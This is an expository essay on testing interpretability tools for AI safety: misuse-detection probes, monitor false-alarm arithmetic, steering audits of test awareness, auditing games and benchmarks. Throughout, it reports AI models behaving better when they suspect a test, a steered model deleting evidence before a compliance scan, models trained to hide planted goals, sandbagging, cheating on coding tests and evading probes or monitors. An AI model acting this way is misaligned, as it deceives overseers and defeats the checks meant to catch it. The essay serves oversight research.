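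Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect prompts that asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Having a second language model read every prompt can double the cost of a service, while a probe adds almost nothing to it because Gemini has already computed the activations. The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts, with attacks of under 10,000 tokens. They tested them on prompts that could exceed 900,000 tokens, where the harmful request was surrounded by large amounts of ordinary code.

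The linear probe fails on long prompts because it scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 5 each, every other token scores −0.1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above zero. In a prompt of 500 tokens, the average is 0.41 and the probe raises an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −0.1, so the probe raises no alarm and gives no sign that it missed the request.

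One remedy is to use only the highest-scoring tokens, but harmless text in a very long prompt has many chances to score highly by accident. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that takes a weighted average within every run of ten tokens, then uses the highest of those averages.

| Method | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
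| Linear probe, averaged | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe, which learns how much weight each token gets | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, highest tokens only | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.93% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, with an overall error of 2.38 per cent, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

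The researchers then combined the selected probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system lets a prompt through if the probe's score is very low and flags the prompt if the score is very high. Flash judges only the prompts in between. The best combination sent 8 per cent of prompts to Flash and had a lower error than either method alone, although the error bars were wide and mostly overlapped.

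The paper sometimes claims more than its main results show. It says in one caption that the probes performed better than language models, and in the text that one probe outperformed all the language models tested. But in the main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had lower errors than every probe. Elsewhere, the researchers say roughly that the probes perform comparably to language models at a fraction of the cost, which is a fair summary.

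The probes also remain weak against determined attackers. The selected probe missed 26 per cent of attacks that developed over several turns and 42 per cent of those written to evade detection. Prompted Flash missed 14 and 21 per cent, respectively. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They tested only one kind of misuse and monitored only users' messages, not Gemini's replies.

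Even so, this is a good example of careful adoption. The researchers chose test data that differed from the training data in ways they expected to see in use, compared the probes with the obvious alternative, and published the failures. Their findings informed the probes Google has put into production. The published error rates come from test datasets, some synthetic, so the rates in live use could be higher or lower.

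### Why most alerts can be false

When setting a probe's threshold, Kramár and colleagues counted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Attacks are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections.

Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful. A monitor detects 95 per cent of the harmful conversations and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others. In a million conversations:

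- 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the monitor flags 9,999 of them.

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts (0.94 per cent) are real. In general, the share of alerts that are real is πd / (πd + (1 − π)f), where π is the share of conversations that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

Catching every harmful conversation would raise the share of alerts that are correct to only 0.99 per cent. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent would raise it to 49 per cent. A developer who hears that a probe is "95 per cent accurate" therefore knows very little about how likely an alert is to be correct.

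These invented rates are close to some real ones. Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation for harm just after it replies, using the model's own written judgement rather than a probe. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the system found 94 per cent of high-priority cases on Claude Fable 5, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Anthropic measured detection against a more expensive classifier, so a harmful conversation that both systems missed wouldn't lower the 94 per cent figure.

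Whether so many false alarms are tolerable depends on what follows an alert. Anthropic's system marks conversations for further investigation without blocking anyone, while separate safeguards act in real time. If the monitor in the example blocked conversations automatically, it would block about 105 innocent users for each harmful one.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If another monitor with the same error rates examined the 10,094 alerts, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about 90 real alerts and 100 false ones would remain. But the mistakes are likely to overlap, because some harmless questions about computer security closely resemble attacks. In the Gemini tests, the selected probe flagged 7 per cent of these questions and prompted Flash flagged 14 per cent. If both flag the same questions, the second check will leave more than 100 false alarms.

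### Internal evidence in system cards

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (autumn 2025) describes what the company believed was the first audit of a leading language model's internals before release. The audit mainly addressed the concern that the model's good results in ordinary behavioural tests might not carry over to real use, because it often wrote that it seemed to be in a test and rarely misbehaved when it did so. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which also tested the model, couldn't rule out that its deception rates were low partly because it recognised the tests.

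Anthropic's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the model's middle layer and compared activations early and late in the final stage of training. On prompts designed to tempt the model into misconduct, several features labelled as representing fake, fictional or machine-generated content became much more active. This was consistent with the suspicion that the model increasingly treated such prompts as artificial, but it showed only an association.

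To check for an effect on behaviour, they steered the model away from 14 directions that seemed related to test awareness. Ten were SAE features and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one that called a scenario fictional and one that called it real. They used 100 artificial scenarios. In one, the model worked for a company, had shared confidential material with students, and could delete the evidence before a compliance scan. It refused without steering, but deleted the files when they suppressed one of the directions. Its answer without steering hadn't mentioned a test, so counting only explicit mentions would have missed any influence of test awareness here.

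Over the whole set, the unsteered model never took a misaligned action, and more than 80 per cent of the time it mentioned being tested. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often. The rate of misaligned actions rose to 8 or 9 per cent in the worst cases but stayed between zero and 5 per cent for most directions.

Any strong disturbance might make a model behave badly, so the researchers also suppressed ten randomly chosen SAE features at the same strength as the other SAE features. Suppressing the random features reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions. Many early steering demonstrations lacked this kind of control. The comparison is less exact for the four directions from contrasting prompts, because the researchers scaled those differently.

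The researchers chose steering strengths by trial and error, and they used 100 prompts, so an increase of 1 per cent is a single answer. Anthropic acknowledges that a direction could mix test awareness with good conduct, in which case suppressing it would directly weaken the good conduct, whether or not test awareness affects how the model behaves. The effect also varied between tests. Suppression led to misconduct in one or a few of 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and in none of a set about financial crime.

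Anthropic concluded that test awareness explained some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement. Even in the worst cases, the model behaved no worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions in about 11 per cent of the 100 scenarios. The audit found no features for deception or secrecy among those that changed most, but the system card calls these experiments "far from airtight".

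The internal evidence mostly made the behavioural results less reassuring, which is a fairly safe way to use an uncertain method. A steering result that wrongly suggests a model is worse than it looks wastes the developer's time on more tests, but one that wrongly suggests the model is safe may lead the developer to skip tests that would have found a problem.

Anthropic repeated the steering on Claude Opus 4.6 and found modest increases in some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic gave two possible explanations. The model might be more willing to help with misuse outside tests, or "this looks like a test" might be part of how it recognises misuse anywhere, so that steering removed a safeguard it would normally have. Mowshowitz thought it shouldn't be very hard to find out which was right. Hua, a researcher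 on the MATS training programme, has taken a useful step towards finding out by training models to act differently under evaluation. Researchers know how such a model behaves outside tests, so they can check whether steering brings that behaviour out.

Later system cards describe using SAE features to search training records. *Section 4b*, hugobowne's unofficial summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, describes an automated process that sampled transcripts during training and looked for features linked to deception, distress and exploiting flaws in the scoring. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic kept the transcripts with the strongest activations, grouped them and had people review them. A mislabelled feature does little harm here, because a reviewer reads the transcript before drawing a conclusion. But people don't review the transcripts that the features miss, so a search that finds little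 deception is weak evidence that deception was rare.

Some of the summaries have the same problem with verbs that Joshi and colleagues found in research papers. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that its interpretability analyses indicated that Claude Mythos 5 "is aware" that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. An active feature for wrongdoing wouldn't establish awareness by itself, just as the deception features in Claude 3 Sonnet didn't show that it was lying. Anthropic was more careful about Claude Sonnet 5, released the same month, saying that the model's internal representations appeared "largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage" and that this had only modestly affected behaviour so far. Even this weaker claim needs a control, because artificial test prompts may differ from real ones in format or length, and a probe could be detecting only that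 difference.

### How much weight the evidence carries

No public document shows Anthropic releasing a model mainly because of a finding about its internals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers the analysis of internals when discussing how reliable the alignment assessment is, as a check on behavioural evidence. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives four arguments that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. One is based on the alignment assessment, and the others concern experience with earlier models and how Anthropic trained the current ones. The report also lists among its limitations the possibility that test awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

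Anthropic made the most important recent change to its risk assessment because of model behaviour. In the September card, it raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the evaluation organisation METR questioned the risk report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

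### What finding nothing is worth

Developers may come to rely more on evidence from model internals. They will be most tempted to claim that they searched a model and found no mechanism for deception. How reassuring this should be depends on how much of the model they searched.

Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30 per cent of a model's computations and finds no deception circuit. Suppose that before the search there was a 10 per cent chance that the model had one. Suppose also that the circuit would sit in one place, was equally likely to be anywhere, and would certainly be recognised if the team reached it. There are two ways for the search to find nothing:

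- The model has a circuit in the unexamined 70 per cent, with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07.
- The model has no circuit, with probability 0.9.

The chance that the model has a circuit is now 0.07 / 0.97, or about 7.2 per cent, down from 10 per cent. A perfect search of 30 per cent of the model has therefore reduced the risk by about 28 per cent.

If p is the initial probability and c is the share of the model searched, the new probability is p(1 − c) / (1 − pc). To reduce the probability from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the team would have to search about 91 per cent of the model. If it recognises only half the circuits it reaches, the effective value of c falls from 0.3 to 0.15 and the new probability is 8.6 per cent. Searching the whole model at that success rate would still leave a probability of 5.3 per cent.

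A team can improve on this by searching first where deception is most likely to be. If the 30 per cent it examines has a 60 per cent chance of containing any circuit that exists, finding nothing there lowers the probability that the model has one to 4.3 per cent. But the team would have to justify the 60 per cent, and current tools may be worst at finding the rare, irregular computations that matter. Nobody knows what share of a large model's computation a search covers. Using an SAE to reconstruct 65 per cent of the variation in one layer doesn't mean the team has examined 65 per cent of the model.

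Finding one mechanism that demonstrably causes deception is enough to show a problem, even if the team has searched little of the model.

### Nanda's argument about reliability

In 2025, writing in a personal capacity, Neel Nanda explained why he no longer believed that interpretability offered a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards for very powerful AI. He had previously accepted an attractive argument that developers should examine a model's internal computations. A sufficiently capable deceptive model could tell developers whatever they wanted to hear, but faking its internal computations would be much harder.

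Nanda accepts that behavioural tests are unreliable but thinks people who argue this don't hold interpretability to the same standard. Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers have no independent record of a model's real computations to measure their progress against. Models seem to combine some tidy structure with a long tail of half-learned rules and special cases. He guesses that deception would be in the tidy part but isn't sure. Proving that deception is absent might require understanding 99 per cent of a model, or 99.99 per cent, and nobody knows which. A capable model might also learn to compute in ways that current tools can't read.

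He suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe, and he doubts that any existing approach can offer this for AI far more capable than people. He isn't very confident in the forecast, since a breakthrough, perhaps by AI researchers, could change it.

He still wants interpretability as one layer among several. A probe that needs little compute can flag conversations for closer review, steering can make tests more realistic, and studying internals can suggest explanations for strange behaviour that researchers then check by other means. A method that misses a lot is still useful if it catches some of what the other layers miss.

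Optimists mostly reply that the tools will improve. In an essay on optimism, Goodfire points to the circuits and orderly structures that researchers have already found and expresses confidence that they can build what is needed. Goodfire sees the open question as whether they can do so before developers widely deploy superintelligent models. If Cammarata's claim that most neurons are readable held up, a search could cover a larger share of a model, but proving that something is absent would still be a problem.

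A stronger reply is that the alternatives may be getting worse. Many developers monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what it writes there and at completing covert tasks without detection. The company considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If written reasoning becomes less informative, an imperfect view of the internals becomes more valuable. This supports adding probes sooner, which is compatible with Nanda's position as long as they don't replace another safeguard.

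### Training against a detector

A developer with a good detector for some fault will be tempted to also use it in training. As with the cat probe, training may then stop the detector from flagging the fault without removing it from the model.

Suppose a model gains one point on its task from a kind of misconduct and loses two points if the detector flags it. Good behavior then scores 0, detected misconduct scores −1, and undetected misconduct scores 1, so training will reinforce undetected misconduct if it ever produces it. The detector then gives the same reading for a well-behaved model and a badly behaved one.

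The risk is greatest when the developer runs *backpropagation* through the detector. Backpropagation calculates how each weight in a network should change to improve the network's score. If the score includes a probe's reading, backpropagation finds the changes to the activations that lower the reading most directly, which may not affect the behaviour.

Goodfire accepts that simple versions of this fail. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published in February 2026, argues that better versions can work, and proposes using interpretability to choose what a model learns from each example. In its illustration, a model trains on text that solves maths problems in the voice of a pirate. Ordinary training teaches both the maths and the voice. Goodfire breaks the update into SAE features by calculating, for each feature i, the average over all tokens of

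fᵢ (dᵢ · g)

where fᵢ is the feature's strength, dᵢ its direction, and g the gradient, which describes how changing the activations at that token would affect the training score. The features with large values show what the example would teach. A developer could then keep the maths and reject the pirate. Simply deleting the pirate direction from the update doesn't work, because the model learns the voice by another route. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid this, and sums up its approach as "not fighting backprop".

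Goodfire's main evidence is an experiment on hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. A probe for hallucinations supplied the reward by reading the activations of a copy of the model kept frozen during training. This prevents the most obvious failure, in which the model earns a better score by changing its own activations rather than what it writes. The model could still learn to write false statements that the probe misjudges. Goodfire reports that hallucinations fell and that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training. It also reports, with surprise, that the probe still worked on the trained model.

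This is evidence against the view that any training on a probe must destroy it. But it comes from the company developing the method, and hallucination is a favourable case because researchers can check factual claims independently, so they would find out if the model had learned to evade the probe. With deception, the probe might be the best check they have, so they could mistake a failure for success.

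Using interpretability in training also risks making it less useful as an independent test afterwards. Goodfire calls this "a real tension" and suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. Faster tools such as SAEs would guide training, while slower, more thorough ones would examine the finished model. How well this works depends on whether the two sets miss the same faults. Suppose that after training there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a fault the training tools can't detect. If the test tools catch 80 per cent of such faults and never raise a false alarm, a pass lowers the chance to about 5 per cent. If they miss most of the same faults and catch only 10 per cent, a pass lowers it only to about 18 per cent. Goodfire concedes that its most successful tools all rely on a common assumption about how models represent concepts. It also describes its solutions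 as hypothetical and says they need extensive testing before anyone uses them near the training of a leading model.

Critics call training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique", arguing that optimising against any method of reading a model eventually makes that method worse. Some accept that selecting parts of an update is different from punishing a model for bad thoughts, but aren't sure the difference is enough to avoid this problem. Others object to Goodfire's aim of replacing the current cycle of training a model, evaluating it and adjusting the training. They regard that cycle as one of the best available assurances that nobody has optimised a model's internals to look good.

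The cycle gives less assurance than this suggests, because repeated evaluation also selects for models that pass the check. Suppose a faulty model has a 10 per cent chance of passing, and a developer retrains until a version passes. If every version is faulty and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the first ten passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. This selection pressure is still far weaker than in backpropagation, which can adjust the weights millions of times, so the critics are right that Goodfire's proposal increases the risk.

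Critics also worry about Goodfire's commercial incentives, doubting that it could make enough money without selling its methods to developers of the most powerful models. *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with two of Goodfire's leaders, notes that the company announced this research agenda alongside a $150 million funding round. Goodfire says it already uses its platform with customers for purposes including interpretable training and monitoring deployed models. Its new role at OpenAI is to analyse models during training. This isn't the same as training on the results, but OpenAI now has more reason to say which tools it reserves for testing.

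### Whether these uses have caused harm

No harm from an internals-based monitor, release decision or training signal appears to have been documented publicly, though developers have reported many cases of misbehaviour by AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), for example, describes Claude running commands on a server through a software flaw and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and it hasn't publicly blamed them on a probe or a mistaken reading of the model's internals.

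The clean record is somewhat reassuring, since developers have mostly used these methods alongside other safeguards, but it is weak evidence because the methods can fail without anyone noticing. A developer can look for missed attacks by having people or a slower, more capable monitor check a random sample of the conversations its probe let through. The sample has to be large because harmful conversations are so rare. If 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, a monitor that misses 5 per cent of those lets through about one harmful conversation in every 200,000.

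## Tests an interpretability method should pass before use

A fairly simple test would have exposed most of the failures described so far. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work, so that a bad method fails before a developer has put much effort into it. The tests catch different errors, so a method can pass several and still be unfit for use.

### A claim that can fail

Before collecting results, the developer should write down what the method is supposed to do, on which inputs, and what result would count as failure, so that nobody can quietly relax the standard later. For example, the developer might claim that a probe catches at least 95 per cent of requests for help with cyberattacks, in prompts of any length the developer accepts, with false alarms on at most 0.1 per cent of ordinary prompts. Test results could show that claim to be false, whereas "the probe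 detects misuse" is too vague to test.

McCann believed he had fully explained a network of about 104,000 parameters. He tested his explanation against four numerical limits he had set before the analysis. One capped the average difference between the network's outputs and those his explanation predicted. The result was 1.74 times the limit, and he reported a near miss instead of raising the limit. He acknowledges that the network was bound to pass the other three. For two of them, he predicted the effect of removing each component with a formula that always gives the same answer as the measurement, apart from rounding. A developer should therefore check that a wrong explanation could fail the test.

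Some tools make it hard to state a testable claim. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles' answers are often too vague to disprove, and that the oracles confidently make up details when asked to be more specific.

Fixing a threshold in advance prevents evaluators from changing the standard after they see the results, but it doesn't show that meeting the standard is useful. For example, a probe could meet its target for detecting a kind of misuse that hardly ever occurs.

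### Random controls and simple baselines

A random control replaces part of the method with noise. For steering, the developer adds random vectors of the same length as the real one, much as Anthropic suppressed random features when it audited Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the real vector beats all 19 random vectors, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, and reaching 0.01 requires beating 99.

The developer can test an explanation method by repeating the analysis on an untrained network, as researchers have done with saliency maps and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). To test a probe, the developer can shuffle the labels and retrain it. A probe that fits shuffled labels almost as well as real ones is memorising its examples, so its training accuracy means little.

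Activation oracles need their own control, because an oracle may only be paraphrasing the text near the activation it receives, or answering from general knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a test in which researchers give the oracle activations taken from identical tokens that followed different text. If the answers don't change, the oracle is probably relying only on the tokens.

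Random controls rule out results that any network or any direction would produce, but they can't show that the method is better than something simpler. The next test therefore compares the method with the strongest simple baseline. In AxBench, for example, a prompt easily beat the steering vectors.

Comparing an internal method with a simpler one is fair only if both get the same resources, including effort spent on tuning. If a team tries 40 steering vectors but only one hastily written prompt, the result mostly reflects the difference in effort. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark of models trained to follow hidden decision rules, gives the simple method and the internal methods the same budget and the same record of questions and answers. It also varies whether the models explain their decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, prompting matched or outperformed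 every internal method. When they were missing or misleading, some methods that trace a decision back to its inputs helped.

A developer who wants a tool for catching dishonest models should therefore run the comparison on models that mislead, because a baseline that wins on cooperative models may be useless on dishonest ones.

### Conditions of use

The method also has to work on inputs unlike those used to build it. The developer should hold out whole categories, such as one language, all the long prompts or all the users from one region, because a random tenth of the data will resemble the rest. Google's researchers found a weakness in their linear probe by testing it on much longer prompts.

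The tests also need to cover new versions of the model. McCann reports that steering vectors taken from one training run of Pythia-70m had the opposite of the intended effect when applied to another. A commercial update usually starts from the previous weights, so the change should be milder, but the developer still has to repeat the tests after every update. Testing on held-out categories still can't cover kinds of input that nobody anticipated.

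Developers should use the same test data to report results for each case as well as the average. To test a steering vector, a developer can run every prompt with and without it and count how many results improve and how many get worse. This exposes vectors like those in Tan's study, which shifted the model's behavior the wrong way on many prompts while the average improved. Breaking the results down by group is also useful, but with enough groups one will look unusual by chance, so developers should check a surprising result on new data before acting on it.

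The developer also has to measure off-target effects. Barez and colleagues propose a specificity score, which divides the effect on the target by the sum of the effects on the target and a list of other behaviours. Suppose a vector changes sycophancy by 30 points and three other behaviours by 5, 5 and 10. Its specificity is 30/50, or 0.6. Leaving the last behaviour off the list raises the score to 30/40, or 0.75. The score also treats all behaviours as equally important, so it's safer to list the effects separately and set a limit for each one that matters.

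Adversarial testing comes last because it takes a lot of work and applies only to the final version. Testers who know how the method works try to defeat it, and they change their approach when an attempt fails. Almost any safeguard can be defeated eventually, so the useful result is how much effort it took. If the testers fail, later attackers with more time or better tools may still succeed. If the developer changes the method in response to the testing, the earlier tests need repeating.

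### The rule of three

Some of the most important claims are about failures that nobody has observed. If a developer sees no failures in n independent trials, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the method's failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A method that fails on a share p of cases has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of showing no failures in n trials. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

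In Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the unsteered model took no misaligned actions in 100 artificial scenarios. Even if those scenarios had been a random sample of real use, the true rate of such actions could have been as high as 3 per cent. To claim a rate under 0.1 per cent, a developer needs about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 if there is one failure.

The trials have to be independent. If a language model writes 3,000 test prompts by varying 30 templates, and the method handles all versions of a template alike, the developer has only about 30 independent trials and can only claim a failure rate below 10 per cent.

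Testing a monitor's miss rate to this standard takes 3,000 harmful conversations, because harmless ones contain no attack to miss. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the developer would have to search about 30 million to find that many. Most developers will write artificial attacks instead, so their bound on the miss rate will apply only to artificial attacks.

The rule also doesn't cover determined attackers, because it assumes that cases arrive at random. An attacker who finds the one prompt in a million that works can use it every time.

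### Models with planted behaviours

Researchers usually can't check an explanation of a neural network against the right answer, because nobody knows how the network works. They can instead test the method on a system that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to an old computer chip whose design is fully known. The results looked plausible but didn't show how the chip processes information.

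Researchers can plant a behaviour in a language model through training and see whether someone else can find it. In a blind *auditing game*, the auditors know that something may be wrong with the model but not what. In the best-known example, from 2025, three of four teams uncovered a model's concealed goal. Games with human auditors are hard to repeat, because auditors who have learned the answer can't play again.

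In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. They then trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran each of 13 set-ups 16 times on every model.

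| What the agent could use | Behaviours found |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that got the target to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The two best set-ups don't use the model's internals. Steering towards honesty made things worse, partly because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

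The results depended heavily on whether the researchers had planted the behaviour by training a model on documents that described it or on example conversations. Among the models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. With SAE features, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 when it could only chat. With the stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered the success rate by between 3 and 4 points on average. A developer who tested only the easiest models would have concluded that the tools work.

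The scoring is also generous, because the agent isn't penalized for nine wrong guesses. Someone auditing a real model has no judge to pick out the right guess, and a wrong one could delay a release or have engineers looking for a fault that doesn't exist. A stricter game would include some models with nothing planted and count how often the agent reports a fault in them.

The agent may cause some of the tools' failures. In a model that cheated on coding tests, an SAE surfaced features for the format of programming-competition problems, yet the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues expect this problem to shrink as agents become more capable. They also cite a game in which auditors who could only observe behaviour failed to identify deliberately underperforming models, so chat-based tools won't always be enough.

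### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave traces that make the behaviour unusually easy to find. For example, if a model is trained to keep a word secret, that word may show up in its activations even when the prompt is unrelated. An auditor can then look for concepts that don't belong in the conversation. A fault that emerged gradually in ordinary training might leave no such trace.

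Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that make a tool look worse than it is. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of the models released with *Pando*. They reached 85.7 per cent of the original model's score on general conversation, but scored only 46.7 per cent on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. Retraining them on the same hidden rules by a different method largely repaired the damage.

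The damage affected the test results. The *logit lens* is a simple tool that converts activations from the middle of a network into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. Across 19 small models from another set, the logit lens revealed the planted behaviour better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). The sample is small and covers only three behaviours, but judging a tool on models with planted behaviours would be risky without checking that the models still work normally.

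Wang and colleagues suggest blending each trained model's weights with the original's:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

Here W₀ is the original weights, W₁ is the weights with the planted behaviour, and q is between 0 and 1. A lower q preserves more of the original model but weakens the behaviour, so the tester looks for a value that keeps enough of both. They also built a more realistic set of models with biases that a medical system could plausibly pick up, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women.

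In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours that models already had, rather than planting them, and tested what caused them by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code in which a function called with the numbers 10 and 2 returns values from 2 to 11. The model said 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had caused the misreading.

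The researchers turned such experiments into 1,294 claims that a particular edit would substantially change a particular behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was no more than 15 points. An AI agent read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It could consult one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, a set of labelled SAE features, or a *natural-language autoencoder*, which writes a description of any activation. The scores below are the probability that the agent rated a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

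| Agent | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the agents, and two of the tools clearly worsened Gemini's performance. Results were similar on a second target model, with more tool calls, and after an overnight search for better instructions. All four researchers had helped to develop activation oracles, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

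The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. For the natural-language autoencoder, a language model found an explicit link in 3 of 479 true claims. The descriptions could also mislead. Gemma once entered "xqc", a famous streamer's name, in a request about streaming channels. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, so the agent wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

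This test has limits too. Anyone who can edit the prompt can find the answer directly, so the test used a task where the tools are least needed. The agents could only read activations, not use steering or patching. Some of the effects may be impossible to predict from any source, and nobody knows the best achievable score. Karvonen and colleagues regard the result mainly as a warning about harder questions, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test without saying so.

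Supporters of these tools often say their real value is suggesting explanations for people to check. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. Four cases don't settle the matter, but they show that the tool's correct suggestions also need to be compared with guesses made without it.

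### Shared benchmarks and the five dimensions

Shared benchmarks make it harder for teams to choose tests that suit their own methods. *MIB* (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) sets standard tasks for methods that look for the circuit behind a behaviour and for methods that look for where a model holds an intermediate result, such as the carried digit in an addition. On the second set of tasks, SAE features did no better than raw neurons. *SAEBench* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) tests SAEs on reconstruction and on practical tasks such as removing gender bias. It found that better scores on the usual measures didn't reliably lead to better practical performance.

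Barez and colleagues go further and propose evaluating every method along five dimensions.

| Dimension | What it asks | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the parts that the method scores as important really affect the behaviour? | Correlate the scores with the effects of changing those parts |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts explain? | Count the prompts on which changing them has a meaningful effect |
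| Stability | Does the finding survive new random seeds, settings and paraphrases? | Repeat the analysis and measure the agreement |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | Remove them, then keep only them, and compare with random sets of the same size |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Compare how well people predict the model with and without it |

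They want researchers to report all five, including the unfavourable ones. This would have helped with many of the papers discussed earlier, in which a high faithfulness score hid an unstable circuit or a good label hid an incomplete feature. The human dimension is closest to the reliance experiments on apartment prices and beer reviews, and researchers will probably skip it because studies with people are slow and expensive.

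The framework leaves open when a developer should adopt a method. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the pass marks are partly arbitrary and that a method may do well on one task and badly on another. Their example baselines are random directions, statistical components of the activations, single neurons and supervised probes. These are sensible for judging an explanation, but a developer who wants to change a model's behaviour also needs to compare the method with prompting the model.

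Researchers can improve a benchmark score without improving the method. One of the measures of completeness is *loss recovery*:

(L_reconstructed − L_removed) / (L_original − L_removed)

Each L is the model's prediction error, measured with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activations, with the activations removed, or with the model unchanged. Suppose these errors are 2.3, 5 and 2, respectively. The score is then (2.3 − 5)/(2 − 5), or 0.90. "Removed" can mean replacing the activations with zeros, with their average or with noise. If a harsher replacement raises the error with activations removed from 5 to 12, the same SAE scores (2.3 − 12)/(2 − 12), or 0.97.

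Researchers may test a method on tasks that favour it without meaning to mislead, and a benchmark that fixes the tasks in advance prevents this. It's harder to prevent a whole field from gradually selecting methods that suit the published tasks. The usual defence is to keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly, and a developer's own unpublished data can serve the same purpose.

### A steering vector for a medical assistant

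Suppose a company's medical chatbot gives in when patients dispute its advice. The engineers have built a steering vector for firmness and want to use it. The figures in this example are invented.

The team first writes down three conditions. The chatbot may abandon correct advice in at most 10 per cent of disputes in any language group. When the patient is right, it may hold firm at most 3 percentage points more often than it does now. The team sets this second limit because a vector for firmness could easily make the chatbot stubborn, for example when a patient points out that it has misread a dose. Finally, the vector must do at least as well on both measures as the best system prompt (instructions that the developer places before every conversation).

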